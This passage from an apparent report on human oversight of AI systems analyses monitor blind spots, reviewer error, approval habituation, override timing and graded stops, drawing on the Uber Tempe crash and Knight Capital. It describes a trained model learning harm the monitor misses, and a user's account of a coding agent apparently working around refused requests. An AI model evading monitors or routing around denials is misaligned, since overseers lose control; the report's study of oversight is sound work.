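Data that works well for one model may work poorly for another. *ActiveDPO* (2025) reports a test in which two language models were each trained on the same three sets of preference data, and the set that gave one model its best result gave the other its worst. Early and late checkpoints may differ in the same way, so labels chosen for an early checkpoint may help a late one less.

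### Confident errors and a shrinking pile of flags

Uncertainty sampling and disagreement sampling both leave the clip with the hidden plate unlabeled, so the models stay confident about it. Machine-gated supervision likewise fails to flag confident mistakes. Choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality could pick that clip, since the models predict a big gap between a clean stack and a wobbling one. But it would miss an error that makes two very different responses look equally good.

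Reviewing only flagged transcripts causes a similar problem, which grows as the system learns. Suppose engineers in the running example penalise the harmful transcripts the monitor flags, and training removes 1,500 of the 2,000. In another 300, the model still does harm, but in a form the monitor doesn't detect. The monitor still raises 8,000 false alarms.

| | Before the update | After the update |
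|---|---|---|
| Harmful and flagged | 2,000 | 200 |
| Harmful and not flagged | 500 | 800 |
| All harmful transcripts | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Monitor's catch rate | 80% | 20% |
| Monitor's precision | 20% | 2.4% |

Reviewers who read only flagged transcripts would see harm fall by 90%, when it has actually fallen by 60%. Almost all the flags they read would be false alarms, so they might conclude that the monitor is too sensitive, although it now misses four in five harmful transcripts. Retraining the monitor on those reviews would make this worse, because it would learn to tell real alarms from false ones but would get no examples of the harm it missed.

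### How large a random share to keep

The usual remedy is to reserve part of the review for cases chosen at random, regardless of their scores. Dubois and colleagues similarly advise reviewers to sample transcripts that a scanner did not flag. They list the right sample size as an open question, but a team can work out a reasonable one from the failure it least wants to miss.

Let q be the share of unflagged transcripts that contain the failure and r the chance that a reviewer recognises it. Let K be the number of checkpoints within which the team wants to find it. For a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the rule of three gives the number of random readings per checkpoint as

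m = 3 / (q × r × K)

In the running example before the update, q is one in 1,980. With r = 0.8 and K = 30,

m = 3 × 1,980 / (0.8 × 30) = about 250

That is a quarter of the experts' 1,000 readings. At Cursor's pace, 30 checkpoints take just over six days. Finding the failure within ten checkpoints would take about 740 random readings per checkpoint. If the failure were ten times rarer, even the 30-checkpoint target would take about 2,500 readings per checkpoint, more than the experts can do. The team would have to accept a longer delay or hire more reviewers. The formula assumes the failure's frequency stays roughly the same. If the failure became more common, it would turn up sooner.

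If the experts would otherwise have spent the 250 random readings on ranked flags, about 60% of which are harmful, they miss roughly 150 harmful transcripts per checkpoint. They miss more when the monitor is good and fewer when more of its flags are false alarms, so after the update in the table, a larger random share would make them miss very few additional harmful transcripts.

The same arithmetic applies to teaching. Suppose one pair of clips in 100 contains a hidden broken plate, and people will make 700 comparisons. Reserving 20% of the comparisons for random pairs gives 140 pairs and a 76% chance of finding at least one broken plate, if people always notice it. A 95% chance takes about 300 random pairs, or 43% of the comparisons. A share that large is easier to accept in preference training than in a search for failures, because some models learned as well from random pairs as from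 selected ones.

One labelled clip will do little to retrain five confident networks, but once reviewers know about the trick, they can search for similar clips and label those as a targeted sample. The random share only has to be large enough to find the first case, because the targeted sample can supply more training data.

The random sample also has to stay random, so the software should draw its cases before anyone looks at the scores, and reviewers shouldn't swap a dull transcript for a more promising one. On busy days, reviewers will be tempted to skip these cases because nearly all of them are harmless.

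## How reliable the reviewers are

A random sample measures how often a system misbehaves only if reviewers can recognise misbehaviour. The calculations so far have either given reviewers a fixed catch rate or treated their verdicts as the truth. It is more realistic to describe a reviewer by two rates that can vary. As before, r is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful case, and f is the chance that they judge a harmless one harmful. Both can change with how rare harm is, how long the reviewer has been working, and what the software has already shown them.

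### Rare cases are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

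A miss can have two causes. The person may be unable to tell the harmful case from a harmless one, or may want more evidence before saying "harmful". Signal detection theory measures the two separately:

sensitivity d′ = z(r) − z(f)

criterion c = −½ × (z(r) + z(f))

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. A reviewer who catches 90% of harmful cases and condemns 10% of harmless ones has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. A reviewer who catches 70% and condemns 2% is about equally good at telling harmful cases from harmless ones, but is more reluctant to condemn, with a c of 0.76.

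The rarity of targets seems to affect mainly how willing people are to report one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became more reluctant to report one by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from non-targets, did not change reliably. Professional screeners were not significantly less affected than novices. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts.

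This reluctance is reasonable if all errors count the same. Among 1,000 cases at 0.25% prevalence, the first of those two reviewers makes about 100 errors and the second about 21. But the second misses three times as much harm, and anyone who tries only to be right as often as possible will drift toward reviewing like the second. Feedback after every case increases the drift, presumably because reviewers keep learning that "harmless" was correct.

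Most of these experiments used a prevalence of 2% to 5%, well above the 0.25% in the running example. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players of a mobile game about airport screening spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players also had less practice at recognising the rare items.

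The drift can go the other way when people get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe classification experiments in which people stretched the definition of a category as its members became rarer. If a reviewer does this as a learner improves, they will start to mark transcripts as harmful that they would once have passed, and the reported rate of harm will stay up while the true rate falls.

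### Long watches and trusted software

Performance also declines the longer people keep watch, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In the classic experiment, published in 1948, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than 25% after that.

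*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes such tasks, in which the signal is fleeting, from screening tasks, in which the image stays until the expert moves on. Watching a robot is the first kind of task, and reading a stored transcript is the second. Mackworth's figures may not apply to transcripts, because the reader can go back over a page, although a tired reader can still skim.

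Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested it in 1999 with a simple flight simulation. People who watched the gauges unaided responded correctly to 97% of the critical events. People who had a usually reliable warning system responded correctly to only 59% of the same events when the system missed them, although the gauges still showed what was happening.

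Transcript reviewers are in the same position when they can see a monitor's flags. They have a reason to read unflagged transcripts less carefully, even though those are where they are supposed to find the monitor's misses.

### One dangerous command per tester

The largest direct test of people who approve an AI agent's actions comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which concerns a deployed coding agent, not a system in training. In auto mode, a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead, so the user no longer has to. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was as safe as a typical user clicking through permission prompts.

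Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, because only the text had changed. The testers blocked the command 143 times, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals give the full breakdown:

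| | Tester blocked | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic tested its own product and published the result in the announcement that made the product the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose by approving. Someone whose own database was at risk would probably check more carefully, though nobody knows by how much. But people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and the gap is so large that the classifier would still be ahead even if the test were considerably biased.

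The comparison also lacks false-alarm rates, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* suggests that blocking too much does not explain the classifier's score, since the version it describes blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that anyone who carefully approved every action would arguably be worse off with the classifier. The August study is consistent with this, because it measured what typical people do, and careful people may do far better.

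The fall from 17% to 5% is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had completed 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of its plans. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people approve the prompts by reflex. It could also mean that plans need changing more often, since people may reject a plan they dislike even if it isn't dangerous. An approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully people review requests unless we know how many they should have refused.

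*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed people who review code changes written by agents. Approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's changes and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Of the reviewers whose rate changed by at least five points, 65% became more lenient. Some of that leniency may be well-founded trust in the agents, but the study's analysis of reviewers' effort in writing comments favours habituation over such trust alone as the explanation.

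### What a prompt lets people see

Sometimes even an attentive reviewer can't judge an action, because the approval prompt doesn't show what it will do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents that misused their access to files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. One prompt asked for permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. Because the study covers only publicly reported incidents, it shows how approval fails but can't be used to estimate how often.

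*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a better prompt helps. In its leading example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, so nothing in the final request looks wrong.

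Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions with one of four interfaces, for a total of 960 decisions. Half of the proposed actions violated the user's instructions.

| Interface | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, original instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
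| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface shows the combined effect, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, with links to the supporting events. Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. The further gain from arranging them was 7.9 points after adjustment, but it may not be real, since the 95% interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. With each of the last two interfaces, people let through 7 of the 30 violations that depended on several intermediate steps.

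The participants were unpaid, the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and only 20 people used each interface. But even with the short description, participants blocked 45% of the unsafe actions, over three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly, but one likely reason for the gap is that half of the requests in this study were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers faced only one planted command per session. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main danger when violations are rare.

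### Whether overseeing wears out the overseer

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an agent erodes the abilities that oversight needs. It builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". Automation takes over the routine work that kept operators skilled and informed, and leaves them to handle rare emergencies for which they are now badly prepared. In the same way, someone who spends the day approving an agent's steps gets little practice at the task, loses track of what the agent is doing, and begins to judge its work by signs such as fluent prose.

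A tired overseer approves whatever is easy to skim. If developers then train on those approvals, training favours confident summaries and simplified plans, which make careful review even harder. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop. They have not measured one, but Composer already learns from its users' responses, so the conditions for one exist.

They respond to several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act partway through a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Another objection is that clearer explanations and logs would solve the problem. They reply that these help, but that people seldom read them closely and no interface prevents fatigue in a long session. A third is that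 better-aligned systems will need less oversight. They answer that nobody has shown this yet, and that alignment by preference training relies on the judgement of the same tired people.

The argument is well supported for short-term lapses of attention but weaker for lasting loss of skill, where the cited evidence includes self-reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. Anthropic's results also suggest a harder objection. If software blocks 89% of dangerous commands and people block 14%, it may be better to improve the software than to train the people. But the team still needs people with known error rates to measure what the software misses.

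### Correcting an audit for reviewer error

Suppose reviewers in the running example correctly flag 70% of harmful transcripts and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If they read the whole run, they would flag 1,750 of the 2,500 harmful transcripts and 9,975 of the 997,500 harmless ones. They would report that 1.17% of transcripts were harmful, nearly five times the true rate of 0.25%. If the team used these verdicts as training labels, 85% of the penalties would fall on harmless behaviour.

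With p as the true rate, the reported rate a is

a = p × r + (1 − p) × f

Collecting the terms in p gives a = f + p × (r − f), and so

p = (a − f) / (r − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Here it gives

(0.011725 − 0.01) / (0.70 − 0.01) = 0.0025

which is the true rate of 0.25%. The correction works only if the team knows f very accurately. The table shows what happens if the team assumes that f is 1% and is slightly wrong.

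| True f | Reported rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 0.87% | −0.18% |
| 0.9% | 1.07% | 0.11% |
| 1.0% | 1.17% | 0.25% |
| 1.1% | 1.27% | 0.39% |
| 1.3% | 1.47% | 0.68% |

A negative rate is impossible, so a team that gets one can at least tell that f is wrong or the sample is too small. The other rows have no such obvious sign of error. Mistakes about r matter much less. If reviewers really catch 60% instead of 70%, the corrected rate is 0.21%.

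The correction removes the bias that false condemnations cause, but not the noise they add. With a simple random sample of 1,000 transcripts, the corrected rate has a standard error of 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.158 for reviewers who make no mistakes. Reviewers would have to read about 9,800 transcripts to match that precision.

In a stratified sample, the team should correct for reviewer error in each stratum separately, because reviewers may behave differently when they read flagged transcripts. The unflagged stratum is harder to correct because only one unflagged transcript in 1,980 is harmful, so about 97% of those the reviewers mark as harmful would be harmless.

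### Planted test cases

To estimate r and f, the team can give reviewers transcripts whose correct verdict it already knows. With 100 harmful transcripts, it could measure a catch rate of 70% with a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. Measuring an f of 1% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 9,900 harmless transcripts, or 825 hours of review at five minutes each. The team has to hide these test cases in ordinary work, because in a separate exam where half of the cases are harmful, reviewers would be more willing to judge a transcript harmful, and the measured r would be higher than r on the job.

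Planted cases may also improve r. Airports in many countries already use software that inserts fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot one. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested the idea on students searching for rare letters among similar ones. In an eye-tracking experiment with 32 students, the researchers mixed 50 planted targets with feedback into 150 ordinary trials without it. The catch rate on the ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, and false alarms did not change significantly.

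The benefit was limited to the kinds of target that the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for both T and O, and when every planted target was a T, they got no better at finding O. A team can plant only failures it already knows about, so planted cases are unlikely to help reviewers notice a new one. As soon as someone finds a new failure, the team should add examples of it to the planted set. The team also has to keep planted cases out of the estimate and the training data.

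The evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts to reduce the effect. Only bursts of common targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. In an audit of rare harm, a small rise in the false-alarm rate f could distort the estimate more than the extra catches improve it. For mammograms, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over a second reader.

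### Second readings, rotation and fewer requests

The value of a second reviewer depends on how the team combines the two verdicts. The table assumes that the two reviewers make mistakes independently and each has an r of 70% and an f of 1%.

| Rule for condemning a transcript | Harmful ones caught | Harmless ones condemned | Readings per 1,000 transcripts | Standard error of corrected rate (points) |
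|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 1% | 1,000 | 0.49 |
| Either of two | 91% | 1.99% | about 1,990 | 0.52 |
| Both of two | 49% | 0.01% | about 1,010 | 0.23 |

To catch harm, the team should act on anything either reviewer flags. When estimating how much harm there is, it should have a second reviewer reread only what the first flagged, which adds about a dozen readings and halves the error. Counting only what both reviewers flag catches less than half of the harm, but the estimate still improves because it includes far fewer false positives.

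Real reviewers' mistakes overlap, though, because some cases are hard for everyone. If the second reviewer wrongly agreed with 30% of the first one's false condemnations, f would fall only to 0.3%. Anthropic's figures show a similar overlap between people and software. Testers blocked 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through. The classifier alone blocked 89.0% of the commands, and counting a block by either would have raised that to 89.6%. Becker and colleagues note that a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect in some visual search experiments but not in others.

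*Habituation at the Gate* recommends rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals by one person. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks, for example after a reviewer misses a planted case. Neither tests whether these measures restore the catch rate. In Anthropic's study, even testers early in a session blocked only 17%, so using only fresh reviewers would have raised the overall rate of 13.6% by a few points at most. Long runs of approvals are also a poor sign of carelessness when harm is rare. If 0.25% of transcripts are harmful, a reviewer who never makes a mistake will pass 277 random transcripts in a row half the time.

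Asking people less often is more promising, provided that the requests software filters out are mostly safe, because a larger share of the rest will then be worth refusing. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them together. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. Mitchell and colleagues also favour reviewing in batches, and having people record their own view before they see the machine's.

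An audit also needs unflagged transcripts, but the team can mix them with the flagged ones and hide the flags until each reviewer has given a verdict. With the equal split between flagged and unflagged transcripts, one in ten would be harmful. Reviewers would see harm often enough to keep looking for it, and they couldn't assume a transcript was safe because it had no flag.

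## Overrides under time pressure

A reviewer who recognises a dangerous action can still be too late to stop it, because a moving car or a running software agent may leave only seconds to respond.

### The time budget

An override prevents harm only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_act + t_system < t_harm

The first four terms are the times a person needs to notice that something is wrong, work out what it is, choose a response and carry it out. The fifth is the machine's delay in raising the alarm and executing the command. The right side is the time left before the harm occurs or becomes impossible to prevent.

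Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 metres per second) when its sensors detect a stationary lorry 150 metres ahead. At that speed, it would reach the lorry in 5.4 seconds. If it brakes at 8 m/s², it needs 48 metres to stop, so braking has to begin within 3.7 seconds. If the software takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the lorry and sound an alarm, the driver has about 3.3 seconds to react and start braking.

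A software agent can also leave little time for an override. Suppose a coding agent starts deleting customer records by mistake, at 50 per second, and the company can reconstruct at most 10,000 of them. The company has 200 seconds to stop the agent before further deletions become permanent. The table compares two ways of responding, using invented times that assume an unhurried pace.

| Step | A person decides, then stops the agent | Software pauses the agent, then a person decides |
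|---|---|---|
| Monitor raises the alarm | 30 s | 30 s |
| Engineer on call sees it | 120 s | after the pause |
| Engineer reads the transcript | 180 s | after the pause |
| Engineer decides | 60 s | after the pause |
| Engineer sends the stop command | 15 s | not needed |
| Agent's queued commands finish | 15 s | 15 s |
| Total before deletion stops | 420 s | 45 s |
| Records deleted | 21,000 | 2,250 |

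Even an engineer who could read the transcript instantly would need 240 seconds, which is too long. Some harm happens in a single step, which leaves no time for an override. An agent that emails a customer list to a stranger has done all the damage once the message is sent, so a person or an automated check has to block it beforehand.

### How quickly drivers take over

Driving researchers have measured how long people take to take over, mostly from ordinary automation in simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It defines takeover time as the interval between a request or critical event and the driver's first intervention, such as braking, steering or pressing a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.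 The longest average came from a test that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

The next table shows how much takeover time changed when studies compared two conditions directly.

| Comparison | Average change |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Driver holding a device | +1.33 s |
| Driver's eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 s |
| Driver looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
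| A takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each rest on five studies or fewer. Age had no consistent effect.

These delays add up. In an urgent situation, Zhang and colleagues' statistical model predicts that a driver who hears an alarm while looking at something other than the road will take an average of 2.15 seconds to respond. Their coefficients imply about 3.25 seconds if the driver is also holding a device and has other traffic to consider, which would use up all the available time in the lorry example. With only a visual signal, the average would rise to about 4.0 seconds and the car would hit the lorry, and many drivers are slower than average.

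Drivers who have more time check the mirrors or adjust their posture before taking over, so a longer takeover time can be a sign of care, while a short one may mean only that the driver had no choice. Several of the studies found fast but hazardous responses, with violent braking or steering, when the time budget was short or the driver's workload was high. Takeover time also covers only the period up to the first intervention, so it doesn't show whether that intervention was the right one. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against making a low average takeover time a design goal and would rather give drivers more time, for example with longer-range sensors.

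It is less clear how much time is enough. Zhang and colleagues summarise one earlier review that considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered 10 seconds adequate. A newer review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), credits Zhang and colleagues with showing that longer time budgets generally lead to slower but better takeovers. They did find that takeovers were slower, but they did not measure quality, and the support they cite for better quality comes from a review of only 11 studies.

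Drivers may well do worse in real emergencies than in these experiments. Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, which makes them react faster, and the averages leave out drivers who never reacted. On the other hand, people may feel less urgency in a simulator, and only five of the studies used a real car.

### A warning 0.2 seconds before impact

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car was driving itself at night when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was crossing the road. The person in the driver's seat had been operating the car for about 19 minutes, according to the report. Uber's engineers were still developing the software, but it was not learning from the drive.

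The timeline below draws on accounts of the investigation in Smart Cities Dive, WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* and the article *Blind Spot*.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg, but did not classify her as a pedestrian or predict that she would cross |
| 1.5 | Planned to swerve around her as if she were standing still |
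| 1.2 | Identified a bicycle moving into the car's path, too late to brake safely |
| 0.2 | Alerted the operator |

That alert came too late for anyone to use. The fastest average takeover time in the studies was 0.69 seconds, but less than a quarter of a second remained, during which the car travelled less than four metres at about 40 miles per hour.

The software alerted the operator late. She could still have seen Herzberg without an alert, but Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had also disabled the system's emergency steering and braking because they behaved erratically, so only the operator could brake hard.

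An alert at the first detection would have left the operator 5.6 seconds, about twice the average takeover time. But software that alerts the operator to every object it cannot classify would raise alarms constantly, and people would soon ignore them. Automatic braking was the better remedy. Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have started to brake more than four seconds before the impact, though the company made this estimate after it knew exactly what to look for.

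### 97 emails and a hurried repair

At Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, staff had far more time and still failed to stop the system. The system was a conventional program, with no machine learning, that split customers' orders and sent them to stock exchanges. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings in the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

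In July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. Because of an earlier change, the function could also no longer detect when an order was complete.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled", Power Peg being the name of the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. In the 45 minutes after the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

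Senior staff noticed the problem almost at once, because a huge position was building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But that account collected trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades were coming from. The limit was not connected to anything that could stop the orders. Their monitoring screen also didn't show the limit, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

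The technology team then tried to repair the program while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held the old function, so new orders now activated it there as well. The team could have disconnected the program without understanding the fault, though this would have interrupted customers' orders. The SEC concluded that the staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. One of Knight's trading groups already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies when losses passed a limit.

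### Stopping first and asking later

Both failures argue for stopping the machine before anyone understands the problem. The cost is a needless stop whenever the alarm is false. Let p be the chance that an alarm is genuine, H the harm that would occur while people investigate, and S the cost of a needless stop. Stopping first is worthwhile if

p × H > (1 − p) × S

which means that p has to exceed S / (S + H). If a needless stop costs $200 and the investigation would allow $20,000 of harm, the threshold is about 1%. The company should then stop the agent even if 98 alarms in 100 are false.

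Alarms need to be more reliable when stopping is itself dangerous. A car that halts in a motorway lane may cause a collision, a two-legged robot falls over if someone cuts its power, and an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. If a needless stop does as much harm as a justified one prevents, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if more than half of the alarms are genuine. Stopping also may not end the damage. When Knight's orders ceased, the firm held about $3.5 billion in stocks it had not meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of others it would have to buy back.

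Graded stops reduce these costs by starting with something milder. For a software agent, the grades might be:

| Grade | Main cost or danger |
|---|---|
| Limit the number of actions per minute | Harm continues, more slowly |
| Block deletions, payments and outgoing messages | The agent may do harm in some other way |
| Pause the agent and save its state | Other systems may be waiting for it to finish |
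| Withdraw its passwords and network access | Legitimate work that uses the same access fails too |
| End all its processes | Unsaved work and evidence may be lost |

Slowing the agent down can give a person enough time to decide. In the deletion example, suppose the software cuts the rate from 50 records a second to 5 after the first 45 seconds. Even if the engineer takes the full 420 seconds, the agent deletes only 4,125 records, fewer than the 10,000 that the company can reconstruct. However, someone has to choose the grade, and a developer who always begins with the mildest will lose time in cases that need the harshest. The software should therefore start with a harsher grade when the possible harm is fast or irreversible.

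### When nobody answers

The person who needs to step in may be asleep, away from the desk or busy with another alarm. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention, shows how to plan for this. When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a warning called a transition demand, which must become more insistent within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre, switching on its hazard lights and slowing to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s². It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting this manoeuvre, except after a severe failure.

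At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation has allowed since an amendment in 2022, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 while braking at that rate. It must therefore be able to drive safely for about half a kilometre after alerting the driver to take over. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or take evasive action itself instead of waiting for the driver, whereas the Tempe car mostly relied on its driver to act.

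The fallback carries its own risks, since the car may stop in a live traffic lane. It also works only if the system detects the problem. The EDPS, the EU's data protection supervisor, warns that a system may register high uncertainty and continue anyway unless its designers have built in a way to hand over control.

Software agents need two fallbacks for when no reviewer responds. An action waiting for approval can expire. An agent that is already running when an alarm goes unanswered should move to the next grade of stop, as with the automatic shutdown OpenAI was building for its evaluations in 2026. The time limit has to be short enough to prevent the harm, because a 30-minute limit would not protect records that disappear in 200 seconds.

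### Authority and practice

A fast stop also requires someone who is allowed to order it without asking first. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment service used from 2014 to 2019 to decide how much support jobseekers received. Officially, advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and no clear guidelines. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. People may also avoid overriding a machine because they expect to be blamed if it turns out to have been right.

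The remedy is to authorize people in advance to override the system when they see a specified condition. Knight Capital could have had a rule to disconnect the program whenever the account passed its $2 million limit and nobody could explain why within a minute. If the losses built up evenly, this rule would have prevented most of the $460 million loss.

Written rules trigger some needless stops and cover only the situations their writers foresaw. People may also write them badly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that users wrote beforehand blocked less overreach than approval of each action or automated review. Those rules set limits on the agent, not permission to shut it down, but the result is still a reason to test written shutdown rules before relying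 on them.

Drills are one way to test overrides. People were one second faster on their second takeover, which suggests that practice helps, and the EDPS cites research in which exposure to failures during training reduced automation bias. A drill can also reveal that the stop button doesn't work or that the person on call lacks the password.

But a drill on live equipment can cause the kind of accident it is meant to prepare people for. In October 2011, Knight ran a weekend disaster-recovery test with artificial data. One of its desks was still using that data to quote prices when trading began on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to the drill's checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, and one of them did so ten months after the drill.

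### Taking over a robot in mid-task

Stopping an AI system takes less skill than taking control of it. *ROVE* (2026), a paper from the robot maker XPENG Robotics and three universities, describes the difficulty of taking over a humanoid robot that puts bread into a toaster and erases a whiteboard. An operator controls the robot by moving their own body, using motion capture and a virtual-reality headset. If the robot's arm is raised while the operator's is lowered, an immediate handover would make the robot's arm jerk down.

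The researchers therefore split the handover into steps:

1. A supervisor sees a likely failure, and the software pauses the robot.
2. The operator looks through the headset and copies the robot's posture as closely as possible.
3. The supervisor switches control to the operator.
4. A filter smooths the first commands so that the joints do not change angle abruptly.

Even skilled operators then go through an adaptation phase, in which they hesitate, pull the hand back or take time to get used to the robot's position. This resembles a driver's fast but clumsy first response. The adaptation phase also affected training. When the researchers trained a policy with HG-DAgger, which copies everything the operator does during a takeover, the policy often hesitated too, and it did worse on both tasks than one trained on demonstrations alone.

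The pause works because a robot at a whiteboard can stand still. The method does not yet cover tasks in which the robot walks as it works, where stopping at the wrong moment could make it fall. If a machine has no safe way to pause, its designers have to choose between an abrupt handover and letting a failing policy run for a few more seconds while the operator gets ready.

### When an agent finds another route

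A person can deny a software agent's request without stopping what the agent is trying to do. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, and then surveyed 115, about deployed coding agents rather than systems in training. One interviewee had refused several requests from the coding agent Codex. It eventually stopped asking and carried on with the task, and the interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals.

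This is one person's recollection, and Salerno and colleagues point out that the agent had not necessarily bypassed anything. Agents are designed to look for alternatives, and users often want them to. An agent that cannot read a confidential file may be able to finish the job without it. But the interviewee had no way to tell whether the new route was consistent with the reason for the refusal.

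A denial can mean "do not read my password file" or "do not do anything that needs my password". Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let users say which they mean. The difference matters most under time pressure, because every new route needs a new decision. Suppose an agent tries five harmful routes to the same goal, one after another, and a reviewer catches each with a probability of 80%. If the reviewer's mistakes are independent, the chance of stopping all five is

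0.8⁵ = 33%

If each of five requests is independently blocked with 95% probability, the chance of blocking all five is only 77%. Forbidding the goal itself takes one decision instead of five, but the agent or its monitor then has to recognise that goal in an unfamiliar form. Withdrawing the agent's password is more reliable because it blocks every route that depends on it, but it also breaks any legitimate step that needs the same password.

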